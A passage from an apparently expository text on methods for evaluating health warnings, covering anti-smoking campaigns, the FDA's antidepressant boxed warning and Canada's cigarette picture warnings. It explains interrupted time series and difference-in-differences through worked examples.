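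Econometric studies mostly agree that the messages reduced smoking but disagree widely about how much. Hamilton's 1972 estimate of 531 fewer cigarettes per adult a year is among the largest. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment* puts the top of the range at 14% of consumption and cites several studies that found only a small effect. Ippolito, Murphy and Sant (1979) found no separate effect. Doron (1979) estimated that anti-smoking publicity since 1964, including the report, had lowered consumption in 1970 by about 900 cigarettes per adult. All these studies had very little data to work with. An annual national series contains only four observations with the messages on the air, so the estimates depend heavily on how each equation handles price, habit and any lasting effect of the report.

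The effect of removing the commercials is just as uncertain. On Hamilton's figures, losing the messages raised smoking by 436 cigarettes per adult more than losing the commercials reduced it. Schneider, Klein and Murphy (1981) also concluded that the ban increased smoking, but they thought it did so by saving companies money and allowing them to cut prices. In their view, the commercials had not affected total consumption. However, advertising spending soon recovered. Manufacturers' inflation-adjusted prices fell for two years, but higher taxes more than offset this for smokers. By contrast, Tremblay and Tremblay argue in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* that a ban weakens competition between companies, which raises prices and so reduces smoking.

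Bans in other countries give a little evidence about the effect of removing commercials alone, because the rule that forced stations to carry the messages was American. *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* reports that Hamilton also studied eleven countries and found that advertising bans had little effect on demand. Several studies of the British ban found a drop in consumption that disappeared within two to five years. If banning commercials alone does little, the rise in American smoking after 1971 was probably due partly to the loss of the messages. None of these studies could measure the effect on children who grew up without seeing a cigarette commercial.

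Evaluators learn more from a campaign that starts and stops many times. In England, the amount of anti-smoking advertising on television varied from month to month between 2002 and 2009. *Effectiveness of tobacco control television advertising in changing tobacco use in England* relates these changes to smoking, after adjusting for cigarette costs and other policies. An increase of about four advertisement viewings per person was followed by a 1.8% fall in average consumption the next month (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 3.1%). In the model, consumption fell by 10.7% over the seven years and would have fallen by 9.5% without the advertisements, which therefore account for about a ninth of the decline. This share is much smaller than Warner's estimate for the American campaign, but the English estimate covers only television advertisements and holds other policies fixed.

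### Who cut back first

Differences between groups, which national totals hide, can help to separate explanations for the decline in smoking after 1964. If information caused the decline, people who were more likely to read about the report, understand it and trust it should have cut back first. Taxes should have produced the opposite pattern, because higher prices usually affect poorer people most, and poorer people have less schooling on average.

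Better-educated people cut back first. de Walque (2004), in *Education, information, and smoking decisions*, used surveys that asked Americans about their past smoking and found that after 1950, when news of the dangers began to spread, smoking fell earliest and furthest among college graduates. Warner notes that college graduates and people who had not finished high school smoked at similar rates in the early 1960s. By the mid-1970s the gap was nearly 10 percentage points, and the rate among the least educated had hardly changed. Cheng and Kenkel (2011), in *U.S. Cigarette Demand*, analysed 23 Gallup polls from 1944 to 2004 and also found that a strong link between schooling and not smoking emerged over time.

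The most precise evidence about the 1964 report comes from pregnant women. Aizer and Stroud's *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health* (2010) used records from 1959 to 1966 that included both the women's own accounts of their smoking and their blood levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Immediately after the report, more educated women reduced their smoking and less educated women did not. The health of the more educated women's babies also improved relative to that of the other babies.

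This is stronger evidence than a fall in national sales. The blood tests show that educated women were smoking less, not just becoming more reluctant to admit it. The change came soon after the report, and a tax rise would be unlikely to cause a decline only among the better educated. But the comparison measures only how much more one group responded than the other. If the report had affected both groups equally, this method would not have detected it.

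Norms may also have spread the response. Aizer and Stroud found that educated women were more likely to cut back if they lived among other educated women. Neighbours may have passed on the news, or smoking may have become less acceptable in those circles. The report could have started either process, with norms as a mediator. But smoking may already have been losing its appeal among educated people, in which case some of the difference would have appeared without the report.

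Education may also stand in for a trait, such as patience or concern for future health, that leads people both to stay in school and to avoid cigarettes. De Walque addressed this using the Vietnam War, when some men went to college to avoid the draft. Their extra schooling had little to do with their attitude to health, so it comes closer to an experiment. He found that education affected both whether people smoked and whether they quit. Grimard and Parent, who used a similar method on different data, found that education mainly stopped people from starting and had little effect on quitting. They also concluded that peers probably mattered more than a better ability to process information.

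Information alone can't easily explain the later history of the education gap. Nearly all American adults must have known by 1990 that smoking was dangerous, yet between then and 2024 the difference in current smoking between people with high and low education grew from 27 to 30 percentage points among men and from 21 to 37 among women, according to *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA*. Aizer and Stroud instead describe a gap that peaked in the 1980s and eventually returned to its original size. They focused on mothers and newborns, while the more recent figures cover adults in general, which may explain some of the disagreement. The early gap is better evidence than the present one that information affected smoking, because the early gap opened while news of the danger was still spreading.

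### Crediting lives saved to tobacco control

Estimates of the lives saved by tobacco control use the same kind of projection. Warner divided Americans by sex and decade of birth and estimated how many in each group would have smoked without the campaign. Among men born in the 1950s, 38% smoked in 1985, and he estimated that 66% would have done so without the campaign. For women born in the same decade, the figures were 32% and 54%. Altogether, he estimated that 91 million Americans would have smoked in 1985, instead of 56 million. He then applied the death rates of smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked to both populations, and took the difference as the number of deaths the campaign had postponed.

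Holford and colleagues (2014) later made a similar calculation, comparing actual smoking since 1964 with a scenario in which tobacco control never began. The death rates in such models are fairly reliable because they come from studies that follow smokers and non-smokers for years, but the number of smokers in the imagined scenario is much less certain. The oldest men in Warner's youngest group were 13 when the report came out, so his figure of 66% depends almost entirely on how older men had behaved.

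Warner checked his estimates by converting them into total cigarette consumption, and the result closely matched that of his demand equation. Both methods assume that smoking would have kept spreading, so the match supports the estimates less than it seems to. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment* recommends treating the birth-group estimates as a sign that the campaign had a substantial effect rather than as exact figures.

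These models estimate the effect of the campaign as a whole because their counterfactual removes all of it at once. Warner's "campaign" includes the research, the publicity, the laws, the change in social norms, and even the tobacco companies' promotion of low-tar brands in response to health fears. Almost any departure from the projected path therefore counts as an effect of the campaign. The models cannot show how many of the lives saved were due to the 1964 report, a pack warning or a tax.

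Other simulation models do divide the credit between policies, but they require an effect size for each policy as an input. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* covers policy changes from 1993 to 2017. It assumes a price elasticity of −0.4 at ages 10 to 17, −0.3 at 18 to 24 and −0.2 at 25 to 34. It also assumes that a full ban on smoking in indoor workplaces reduces smoking by 6%, and a ban in restaurants by 2%. When several policies apply, the model multiplies their effects, with some adjustments where one policy strengthens another.

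The effect sizes come from earlier studies, so any mistake in those studies affects how much of the fall in smoking the model assigns to each cause. Suppose the price of cigarettes rises by 50% and a workplace ban begins in the same year. With an elasticity of −0.2, the price rise cuts smoking among people aged 25 to 34 by 10% and the ban removes 6% of what is left, for a total fall of 15.4%. Most of the fall appears to come from the price rise. If the true elasticity were −0.1 and the true effect of the ban 11%, most of the fall would come from the ban. The total would be almost the same, at 15.5%, so surveys of how many people smoke would fit both versions equally well.

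## Using a sharp start date: warnings on antidepressants

Annual cigarette figures contain few observations around 1964, and smoking changed gradually. Evaluators can isolate a warning's effect more easily when it begins on a known date and they have monthly or quarterly data from before and after. They can then use an interrupted time series, which tests for a change in the level or slope of a series at the date a measure starts. A slow shift in norms may change a trend over several years, but it is unlikely to cause a sudden drop just as a warning appears.

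Evaluators usually fit an equation of this form:

Y = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × after + b₃ × time after + error

Y is the outcome in a given quarter, such as the number of people per 100,000 who take a drug. "Time" counts quarters from the start of the data. "After" is 0 before the warning and 1 from then on, and "time after" counts the quarters since the warning began. The coefficients have these meanings:

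- b₀ is the level at the start of the series.
- b₁ is the earlier trend, the change per quarter before the warning.
- b₂ is the level change, the jump or drop when the warning begins.
- b₃ is the slope change, the new trend minus the old one.

The counterfactual is the pre-warning trend continued, b₀ + b₁ × time. The estimated effect in any quarter after the warning is b₂ + b₃ × time after.

In an invented health plan, 500 of every 100,000 teenagers take an antidepressant at the start, and the number rises by 10 a quarter. A warning begins after 12 quarters, when the old trend would have reached 620. The actual figure is 520, so b₂ is −100. Use then falls by 5 a quarter instead of rising by 10, so b₃ is −15. Eight quarters later, the old trend would have reached 700, but the actual figure is 480. The estimated effect is −220, a 31% reduction from the trend. A before-and-after comparison would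 show a fall of only 130, from 610 in the last quarter before the warning, because it leaves out the further rise of 90 expected if the old trend had continued.

The estimate is credible under four conditions. Evaluators must know when the warning began and must not have picked the date by searching for the largest break. They must have enough observations before and after that date to estimate both slopes. The earlier trend must have been stable enough to extend. Nothing else that affects the outcome can have changed at the same time. Evaluators cannot confirm this last condition from the series alone, because the equation counts any change at that date as an effect of the warning.

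### A fall in prescribing at every age

In October 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. A year later it told manufacturers to add a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to every antidepressant label. The warning took effect in early 2005, and the FDA extended it to young adults in 2007. The FDA meant the warning to make doctors watch new patients more closely, not to stop them prescribing the drugs.

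The FDA acted on an analysis of clinical trials in children. *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) reports that suicidal thinking or behaviour was 1.95 times as common among children given an antidepressant as among those given a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). All three authors are former FDA scientists, and two contributed research to the original decision.

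In the best-known evaluation, *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (2014), Lu, Zhang and colleagues used quarterly records from 11 American health plans, covering about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults. They had 15 quarters of data from before the warnings and 24 from after. They left out the five quarters from October 2003 to December 2004, when the FDA was issuing its advisories and news coverage was most intense. Their model adjusted for seasons and for correlation between neighbouring quarters, which would otherwise make the confidence intervals too narrow.

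The table gives their estimates for the last quarter of 2006, relative to the projected trend, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Age | Antidepressant use | Poisonings by psychotropic drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10–17 | −31.0% (−33.0 to −29.0) | +21.7% (+4.9 to +38.5) |
| 18–29 | −24.3% (−25.4 to −23.2) | +33.7% (+26.9 to +40.4) |
| 30–64 | −14.5% (−16.0 to −12.9) | +5.2% (−6.5 to +16.9) |

About 1,550 per 100,000 adolescents took an antidepressant that quarter, compared with about 2,250 if the earlier trend had continued. Use had been rising, then abruptly began to fall. Suicides did not change in any age group.

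The fall in prescribing is good evidence that something happened between late 2003 and early 2005, but the warning was not the only possible cause. By leaving out five quarters, the evaluators avoided choosing a single start date, but their estimate combines the effects of everything that happened during those 15 months. Lu and colleagues therefore describe it as the effect of the warnings and the media coverage together. British television had also broadcast two programmes about suicidal behaviour and the antidepressant paroxetine, in October 2002 and May 2003, before the FDA said anything.

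Some evidence suggests that publicity mattered more than the label. When the FDA extended the boxed warning to young adults in 2007, antidepressant use in that group did not fall abruptly again, although doctors had already cut back by then. Kafali, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Long-Run Trends in Antidepressant Use Among Youths*, note that boxed warnings on drugs for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder did not reduce children's use of them, possibly because there was no media campaign. In the Netherlands and the UK, use of the most common type of antidepressant changed during periods of heavy coverage, according to *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings*. Use still doubled in both countries between 2000 and 2010.

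Drug marketing was also changing. Stone and colleagues note that several leading brands lost their patents in this period and that manufacturers cut antidepressant promotion by about 35%, or $800 million, between 2004 and 2006. Prescribing fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54, which they think fits a marketing cut better than a warning about children. Lu and colleagues instead interpret the fall among adults as a spillover from the warnings.

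If marketing caused the 14.5% fall among adults and affected adolescents equally, the warnings account for only about half of the 31% fall among adolescents. In absolute terms, use fell more among adults (by 1,621 per 100,000) than among adolescents (by 696), because adults used far more antidepressants to begin with. Subtracting the adult change on that scale would imply that the warnings increased adolescent prescribing, which is hard to believe. Proportional changes are probably the better comparison, and on that scale use fell most in the group that the warnings were about.

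Even if the warnings caused most of the fall, a label that users read may not have a similar effect. Doctors control prescriptions, and one doctor who becomes more cautious changes the treatment of many patients. Doctors also have a legal reason to comply, which smokers reading a pack warning do not. In the Cato Institute article *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, Khan, Arora and Prasad (2026) argue that the boxed warning exposed doctors who prescribed antidepressants to malpractice suits if a patient attempted suicide, while doctors who prescribed nothing could cite the warning as a defence.

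### The dispute over poisonings

Hospitals recorded self-harm inconsistently, so Lu and colleagues used hospital admissions and emergency visits for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, mostly tranquillisers, as a proxy for suicide attempts. An earlier validation study had found that about 80% of such poisonings were suicide attempts, and that they made up 38% of all attempts. The estimated increase was 2 poisonings per 100,000 adolescents and 4 per 100,000 young adults, or about 77 extra cases among 2.5 million people.

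Critics objected that most suicide attempts do not involve these drugs and that many of these poisonings are not suicide attempts. Mad in America's *Here's the Real Data* reports that the critics included Catherine Barber and Matthew Miller, who had helped to write the validation study. Barber, Miller and Deborah Azrael examined national data on self-harm and concluded, in a letter quoted by the BMJ, that there was "no increase in suicide attempts or deaths in young people".

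Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014), in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum, Nardo, Bartlett, Moore, Case, Gøtzsche*, rechecked the measure in three health plans that recorded self-harm more regularly. It captured roughly 30% to 60% of suicide attempts. Among adolescents, 62% to 80% of the poisonings were deliberate overdoses, but in some other age groups and plans the figure was as low as 35%. They argued that missing many attempts makes a real change harder to detect but does not create a false one. This is correct only if the share missed stays about the same over time.

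A more serious problem is that some of the poisonings were not suicide attempts. In the study's adolescent group, the projected trend gives about 100 poisonings a quarter, and the estimate is about 122. If 62% to 80% of the expected 100 were deliberate, the other 20 to 38 had causes such as accidents or recreational drug use. Those cases would need to have risen by 58% to 110% to explain the whole increase, which seems unlikely. But the bottom of the confidence interval is only about 5 extra poisonings, which a rise of 13% to 25% would explain. Some critics suspected stimulant misuse, which was causing more poisonings at the time.

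The results for boys and girls also fit poorly with the idea that lost treatment caused the increase. Antidepressant use fell by 35% among girls, but their poisonings rose by only 2% (confidence interval −3% to +7%). Among boys, use fell by 26% and poisonings doubled, although that estimate is imprecise (27% to 182%). If undertreatment were the cause, poisonings should also have risen noticeably among girls. Young men and women, by contrast, had similar falls in use and similar rises in poisonings.

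On earlier trends, Lu and colleagues replied that they had specified the date in advance and found a break there, not a gradual rise. They said the national figures cited by Barber's group seemed to show spikes in self-harm in 2004 and 2005, but that they could not draw conclusions without a longer baseline. A separate response, *Authors' reply to Mosholder and colleagues*, notes that those critics agreed that poisonings had risen. The dispute with them is therefore about what caused the rise and whether it reflects suicide attempts.

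### Suicide deaths and the projected trend

Khan and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that the boxed warning led to 2,365 excess suicides among adolescents and 3,593 among young adults from 2005 to 2010. Their interrupted time series uses national death certificates, so it does not rely on the poisoning measure, but its result depends on how long the earlier decline in suicide would have continued without the warning.

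The adolescent suicide rate fell from 6.4 per 100,000 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2002, or by about 0.18 a year. Extending that line gives about 2.8 in 2010. The excess of 2,365 deaths works out at 0.9 per 100,000 a year, which implies that the actual rate averaged a little over 4. If we instead assume that the rate would have stayed at 4.2 without the warnings, almost none of the excess remains. As with Warner's estimates for smoking, most of the effect depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued.

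Stone and colleagues object that the timing is wrong. Between 2004 and 2007, when youth prescribing was falling, the suicide rate fell by 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 30% among those aged 15 to 19. These falls are large partly because the rate for girls was unusually high in 2004. Measured from 2003, they are about 5% and 8%. Still, there was no increase in those years to attribute to the warning.

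Stone and colleagues say that youth prescribing had recovered to its 2004 level by 2011, and that the sharpest increase in suicide among girls began in about 2013. Antidepressant prescriptions for people aged 12 to 17 rose by 43% between 2016 and 2022. If the fall in prescribing had caused more suicides, the recovery should have reduced them.

In their Cato Institute reply, Khan and colleagues accept that a direct causal link is difficult to establish. They argue that the dip after 2005 may have continued an earlier decline and that the warning's effect was delayed because pharmacies kept dispensing stock with old labels. But prescribing fell quickly, so old labels cannot explain why suicides would respond years later. Accepting a long delay also gives up the main advantage of a sharp start date, because a rise that begins eight years after a warning could have many other causes and no sudden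 break connects it to the warning.

Both sides also cite Europe, where suicide among teenagers was generally stable or falling. Stone and colleagues think this counts against Khan's argument, because European labels are stricter and state that most antidepressants should not be used to treat under-18s. Khan and colleagues think it supports their argument, because the European text is not in a box. The comparison cannot settle the dispute because the two sides classify the same label differently.

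It is also uncertain whether antidepressants prevent suicide in young people. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) concludes that studies following individual patients point to a protective effect in adults and to no increase in completed suicide in younger people. A fall in prescribing would cause deaths among the young only if antidepressants protected them, and finding no increase in suicide does not establish that they do.

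### The 2024 review and the regulators

*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, a systematic review by Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), makes the broadest case against the boxed warning. Halsey (2024) reports in *FDA Black-Box Warnings on Antidepressants Linked to Reduced Treatment* that the reviewers screened 1,841 reports published between January 2003 and October 2022, found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings, and kept the 11 that measured abrupt changes in a trend. This rule excludes simple before-and-after comparisons, but every study that passes it still assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the warnings. Three of the reviewers, including Soumerai and Lu, had also worked on the 2014 study.

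The studies agree most closely about treatment. MDedge's *FDA Antidepressant Warnings Tied to Increase in Suicidality* reports that seven studies found abrupt falls of 20% to 50% in antidepressant treatment, and four found falls of 20% to 45% in doctor visits for depression and in diagnoses. Only three studies support the finding that poisonings and suicides rose. The FDA wanted closer monitoring of young patients, but the one study that measured this found that fewer than 5% received the recommended follow-up both before and after the warnings. The reviewers advise caution about a conclusion that rests on one study, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

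The reviewers say that no study found any improvement in mental health care, but *Duty to Warn*, an article defending the warning, cites research in which young people newly diagnosed with depression became more likely to receive psychotherapy after the warning. The article also describes the fall in prescribing as the caution that the FDA had intended. Whether the fall was a success or a harm depends on whether the patients who went without the drug would have benefited from it, which prescription counts alone cannot show.

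The FDA has kept the boxed warning, and a spokesperson told MDedge that the agency generally does not comment on specific studies. It has removed suicide warnings from other medicines, and in January 2026 it asked the makers of the weight-loss drugs Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound to delete theirs after finding no increased risk, as Bloomberg Law's *FDA Wants Suicide Warning Removed From Weight-Loss Drugs* (2026) reports. By contrast, in October 2026 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced a boxed warning in patient leaflets for antidepressants and a card in or on the medicine box, while stressing that it did not want to discourage use.

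Khan and colleagues propose removing the American boxed warning and observing the effects. Removal would give evaluators a second date to study, as the end of the anti-smoking broadcasts did. An abrupt rise in prescribing would strengthen the case that the warning had been holding it down. But removal would also make headlines, so evaluators would again struggle to separate the label's effect from that of the publicity. Changes in suicide rates would be even harder to interpret, because suicide is rare and its rate was already changing for reasons that nobody has fully explained.

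### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Warnings about aspirin in the 1980s are a more encouraging example. Reye's syndrome is a rare and often fatal illness that damages the brain and liver, mostly in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Studies began linking it to aspirin in 1980, the Surgeon General issued an advisory in 1982, and the FDA required warning labels in 1986. Parents could easily avoid aspirin because other medicines also reduce fever. Lu and colleagues credit prominent news reports with greatly reducing aspirin use in children and helping to eliminate the disease.

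Most of the decline came before the compulsory labels. CDC surveillance recorded 555 cases in 1980 but fewer than 100 in 1985, and no more than 36 in any year from 1987. An evaluator who compared the years before and after 1986 would credit the labels with a fall that was already more than four-fifths complete. The early publicity is much more likely to explain most of the decline, although case numbers also varied with the severity of each flu season.

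An interrupted time series centred on 1986 would have trouble here too. A straight line through the 1980 and 1985 figures reaches zero within about two years. Any case after that would lie above the projection, which would make it look as if the labels had caused Reye's syndrome. A model of proportional decline avoids this absurd result, but so few cases remained by 1986 that it would provide little evidence of how many the labels prevented.

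## Comparing with another country: Canada's picture warnings on cigarettes

An interrupted time series cannot separate the effect of a warning from the effects of anything else that changed on the same date. A comparison group can account for some of those other changes. If smoking is falling in two similar countries and only one introduces a warning, researchers can use the decline in the other to estimate what would have happened without the warning. Canada became the first country to require picture warnings on cigarette packs around the start of 2001, while the United States kept its text warnings. Researchers have estimated the effect of the Canadian pictures several times, often using the United States as the comparison. Their estimates range from almost no effect to a fall of nearly a fifth in the number of smokers.

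### Subtracting the comparison group's change

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that got the warning. In two invented countries, the share of adults who smoke changes like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country with picture warnings | 25% | 20% | −5 points |
| Country without them | 24% | 21% | −3 points |
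| Difference | +1 point | −1 point | −2 points |

The second country's fall of 3 points stands in for what would have happened in the first country without the pictures. The other 2 points are the estimated effect. Evaluators usually get this number from an equation, which also lets them adjust for prices and other influences:

Y = b₀ + b₁ × treated + b₂ × after + b₃ × (treated × after) + error

"Treated" is 1 for the country with the pictures and 0 for the other. "After" again switches from 0 to 1 when the pictures appear. In the example, b₀ is 24 (the comparison country's starting level), b₁ is 1 (the gap between the countries at the start), b₂ is −3 (the change both countries share) and b₃ is −2 (the effect).

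The method removes constant differences between the countries, including unmeasured ones, but not differences that change over time. It therefore relies on the parallel trends assumption, that both countries would have changed by the same amount without the warning. If the first country was also banning smoking in restaurants and would have had a fall of 4 points anyway, the true effect of the pictures is only 1 point. Evaluators can check whether the two countries had similar trends before the warning, but they cannot observe whether those trends would have stayed similar without it.

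As with the antidepressant figures, the result also depends on whether the evaluator compares changes in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting rate. The choice matters less for Canada and the United States because their smoking rates were similar in 2000.

### Two answers from the same smoking rates

The FDA made the first of these national comparisons for a rule it issued in 2011, which would have put pictures on American packs. For each country, it fitted an equation that used inflation-adjusted cigarette taxes to data from the years before Canada introduced its pictures, then projected smoking forward to 2009. As Irvine and Nguyen explain, actual smoking differed substantially from the projection in Canada, but also in the United States, which had no pictures. The FDA attributed to the pictures only the difference between the two gaps, which was 0.088 percentage points,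 or about 0.4% of the American smoking rate.

A warning can be worth introducing even if its effect is too small for a smoking survey to detect. The FDA predicted that its rule would result in 213,000 fewer American smokers in 2013. Using a 3% discount rate, it valued the benefits at about $630 million a year, against costs of about $29 million.

Huang, Chaloupka and Fong (2014) used the same national smoking rates, which ran from 1991 to 2009 for Canada and from 1994 for the United States. They fitted one difference-in-differences equation to both countries, with smoking measured on a logarithmic scale. They ran it six times, using three measures of cigarette taxes or prices, each with and without a separate trend for each country. The estimated effect of the warnings was statistically significant every time and ranged from −0.13 to −0.22, a fall in smoking of about 12% to 20%. For the United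 States, where the smoking rate averaged 23.9% before 2001, that would be a fall of 2.87 to 4.68 percentage points, or 33 to 53 times the FDA's estimate.

The FDA's figure is weak evidence that the effect was small. It comes from equations fitted to a few years of annual data, at most seven for the United States, and then projected nine years forward. Huang's team found that the figure's size and even its sign changed when they replaced taxes with prices or fitted the equations to the whole period. The FDA's method also did not test whether the figure differed from zero. A single equation for both countries makes better use of scarce data, but it assumes that smokers in both countries respond to prices in the same way.

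The larger estimates are that the pictures reduced smoking by 12.1% to 19.6%. The top of that range leaves almost nothing for price rises, new smoking bans or the existing trend to explain. In Canada's tobacco survey, 24.4% of people smoked in 2000, and the yearly figures from 2001 to 2009 average 19.5%. If the pictures reduced smoking by 19.6%, that average would have been about 24.3% without them, almost the same as in 2000. A 12.1% reduction implies an average of about 22.2% without the pictures, which is easier to believe.

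Huang's team did not control for smoke-free laws, advertising restrictions or anti-smoking campaigns, but they argue that American policy tightened at least as much as Canadian policy after 2000. At least 41 states strengthened their laws on tobacco advertising, sampling or sales to young people between 2001 and 2008, and "truth", a national campaign aimed at young people, began in 2000. If American policy did tighten more, their method would understate the effect of the pictures. They still advise interpreting the estimates cautiously.

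Their own figures on smoke-free laws suggest the opposite. In Canada, these laws protected about 5% of the population at the start of the decade, and every province and territory had one by 2009. In the United States, 26 states had adopted comprehensive laws, some of them before 2001. The SimSmoke model's effect sizes imply that a full ban in workplaces and restaurants reduces smoking by about 8%. If coverage grew by 50 percentage points more in Canada than in the United States, the laws would account for an extra fall of about 4% by 2009, and less on average over the period, which is a substantial part of a 12% effect but not all of it.

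The way the data were collected may also have created a difference between the two countries. The Canadian rates cover people aged 15 and over and the American rates people aged 18 and over, so a faster decline among teenagers would look like an effect of the pictures. The Canadian rates also come from four surveys that interviewed people in different ways. Their results can differ by several points, as the figures for 2001 showed.

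Beleche, Lew and colleagues (2018), in *Are Graphic Warning Labels Stopping Millions of Smokers*, re-examined the work of Huang's team. They showed that this method can produce a spurious effect if trends are not parallel, if the equation omits an important influence, or if it ignores serial correlation, the tendency of unexplained ups and downs to persist from one year to the next. They concluded that the effect of the Canadian pictures on smoking rates remains uncertain, not that the pictures had no effect.

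### Surveys of individual Canadians

Two other economists, Gospodinov and Irvine, combined individuals' answers about their smoking in the tobacco survey with cigarette prices for each province and month. They compared the six months before the pictures with the six months after, and found no effect on how many people smoked and only mild evidence that smokers smoked less each day.

A short study period leaves less time for other policies to affect smoking, but it can only detect a quick response. The law applied to packs printed from the start of 2001, so shops were still selling some older packs early in the year. Smokers may also need several attempts to quit. The result is evidence against a large, immediate fall in smoking, but not against a gradual one.

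Azagba and Sharaf (2013), in *The effect of graphic cigarette warning labels on smoking behavior*, used data from 1998 to 2008 from a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly. The analysis of smoking included 4,853 people, and the analysis of quit attempts included 1,549 smokers. After the pictures appeared, the odds of smoking were 13% lower. Odds are the number of smokers divided by the number of non-smokers, so the number of smokers falls by less than 13%. If 24.4% of people smoke, the share drops to 21.9%, a fall of 2.5 points or about 10%. The odds that a smoker tried to quit were 33% higher (95% confidence interval 19% to 49%). If 40% of smokers had been trying each year, that would raise the share to 47%.

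The survey's timetable makes these results hard to attribute to the pictures. Interviews took place every two years, mainly between May and the following January, so Irvine and Nguyen note that there were almost none between the end of January 2001 and May 2002. In practice, the analysis compares smoking before the pictures with smoking at least 16 months later, when several other things had changed. Azagba and Sharaf got similar results when they allowed more time for the new packs to reach shops, but a delay of a few months would hardly change which interviews counted as "after".

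### A price rise of almost 70%

The largest of the other changes was a rise in Canadian cigarette prices of almost 70% after inflation between December 2000 and December 2003. Irvine and Nguyen assume a price elasticity of −0.2, which they consider conservative. At that elasticity, a 70% price rise would cut consumption by 14%. Sales fell by 16%, from 43.0 billion cigarettes in 2000 to 36.1 billion in 2003, so on this calculation the price rise accounts for nearly all of the decline.

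The result depends on the elasticity, and simple multiplication is only approximate for such a large price rise. If the elasticity is the same at every price, each further 1% increase in price reduces the remaining total by 0.2%, and the predicted fall is 10% instead of 14%.

| Price elasticity | Fall from simple multiplication | Left for everything else | Fall with a constant elasticity | Left for everything else |
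| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 7% | 9 points | 5% | 11 points |
| −0.2 | 14% | 2 points | 10% | 6 points |
| −0.3 | 21% | −5 points | 15% | 1 point |

All of these elasticities are within the range that Irvine and Nguyen take from earlier research. The part of the decline that price does not explain includes the existing trend as well as any effect of the pictures, and sales had already fallen by 4.6% in 2000. The calculation shows only that price could explain the whole decline.

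Differences between provinces support the price explanation. The same pictures appeared across Canada, so they cannot easily explain why smoking fell more in some provinces than in others. *Cigarette Taxes and Smoking Participation*, an earlier paper by Azagba and Sharaf based on the same panel survey, found that Newfoundland and British Columbia had the smallest tax increases and the smallest falls in smoking between 2000 and 2002. We would expect this pattern if taxes caused much of the decline, but two provinces are not much evidence, and provinces differ in other ways.

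### What the sales figures can rule out

Irvine and Nguyen tried to avoid the problems of the surveys by using data on monthly cigarette shipments from manufacturers to shops between 1995 and 2005. They first ran an interrupted time series on Canadian sales alone, then a difference-in-differences comparison with American sales. They controlled for cigarette prices, alcohol prices and unemployment in both analyses, and found no statistically significant effect of the pictures in either.

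They also checked several other explanations for this result. Manufacturers did not appear to have stockpiled packs with the old labels before January 2001. American sales showed no abrupt change at that date, as we would expect in a country without the pictures. They still found no significant fall in sales when they allowed the effect to begin one, two or three years later.

A result that is not significant still leaves a range of possible effects. The published estimates and standard errors imply the following ranges:

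| Analysis | Estimated change in sales | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada alone, immediate change | −4.4% | −10.0% to +1.6% |
| Canada compared with the US | −3.7% | −10.5% to +3.5% |
| Canada compared with the US, with a separate Canadian trend | −5.5% | −13.5% to +3.2% |

These ranges exclude a 20% fall in sales but include a 5% fall. A 12% fall, the low end of the estimates by Huang's team, is outside the first two ranges but inside the third. Detecting an effect as small as the FDA's 0.4% would require a standard error about eighteen times smaller. Irvine and Nguyen conclude that Americans should not expect picture warnings to reduce sales notably, but their data cannot support this if a 5% decline counts as notable. In 2011, 5% of American smokers was about 2.2 million people.

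Sales and smoking rates can also change by different amounts. If the people who quit were mostly light smokers, a 12% fall in the number of smokers would reduce cigarette sales by less than 12%. The average number of cigarettes smoked per day by the remaining smokers would then rise. Irvine and Nguyen looked for such a rise in the tobacco survey and did not find one large enough to reconcile the two series.

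The comparison with American sales still relies on parallel trends. Before 2001, sales fell faster in the United States, where prices were also rising more. After adjusting for price, Irvine and Nguyen found no significant difference between the two trends. But they estimated the difference at about 0.1% a month, with a standard error of the same size. The test could miss a difference that small, even though it would add up to about 6% over five years, which is more than the estimated effect of the pictures.

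The comparison also assumes that price affected smoking equally in both countries, though separate equations for each country suggest it didn't. At the starting price, the elasticity was between −0.44 and −0.53 in the Canadian equations, −0.09 in the American one, and about −0.15 in the combined equation. If Canadians were more sensitive to price, the combined equation attributed too little of the Canadian decline to price and too much to the pictures.

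#### One country with pictures and one without

The comparison contains 262 monthly observations but only two countries. If a new law also reduced Canadian smoking from 2001 onwards, it would affect every later month in the Canadian data, and collecting more months would not help to separate its effect from that of the pictures. Ordinary standard errors treat the months as largely independent and so understate the uncertainty.

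Irvine and Nguyen argue that this strengthens their finding, because they saw no significant effect even with standard errors that make significance too easy to reach. They are right that correcting the standard errors would not make the effect significant. But it would widen the confidence intervals, so the data rule out fewer effect sizes than the table suggests.

They recalculated the uncertainty with two methods designed for very few groups and got p-values of 0.54 and 0.92. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the pictures had no effect. If both p-values refer to the estimate of −3.7%, they imply standard errors of very roughly 0.06 and 0.38, compared with the original 0.037. The first would allow for a fall in sales of up to about 15%, and the second for a fall of about half, so with the second the comparison would rule out almost nothing. The large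 gap between these results shows that data from only two countries can establish little about chance differences between them.

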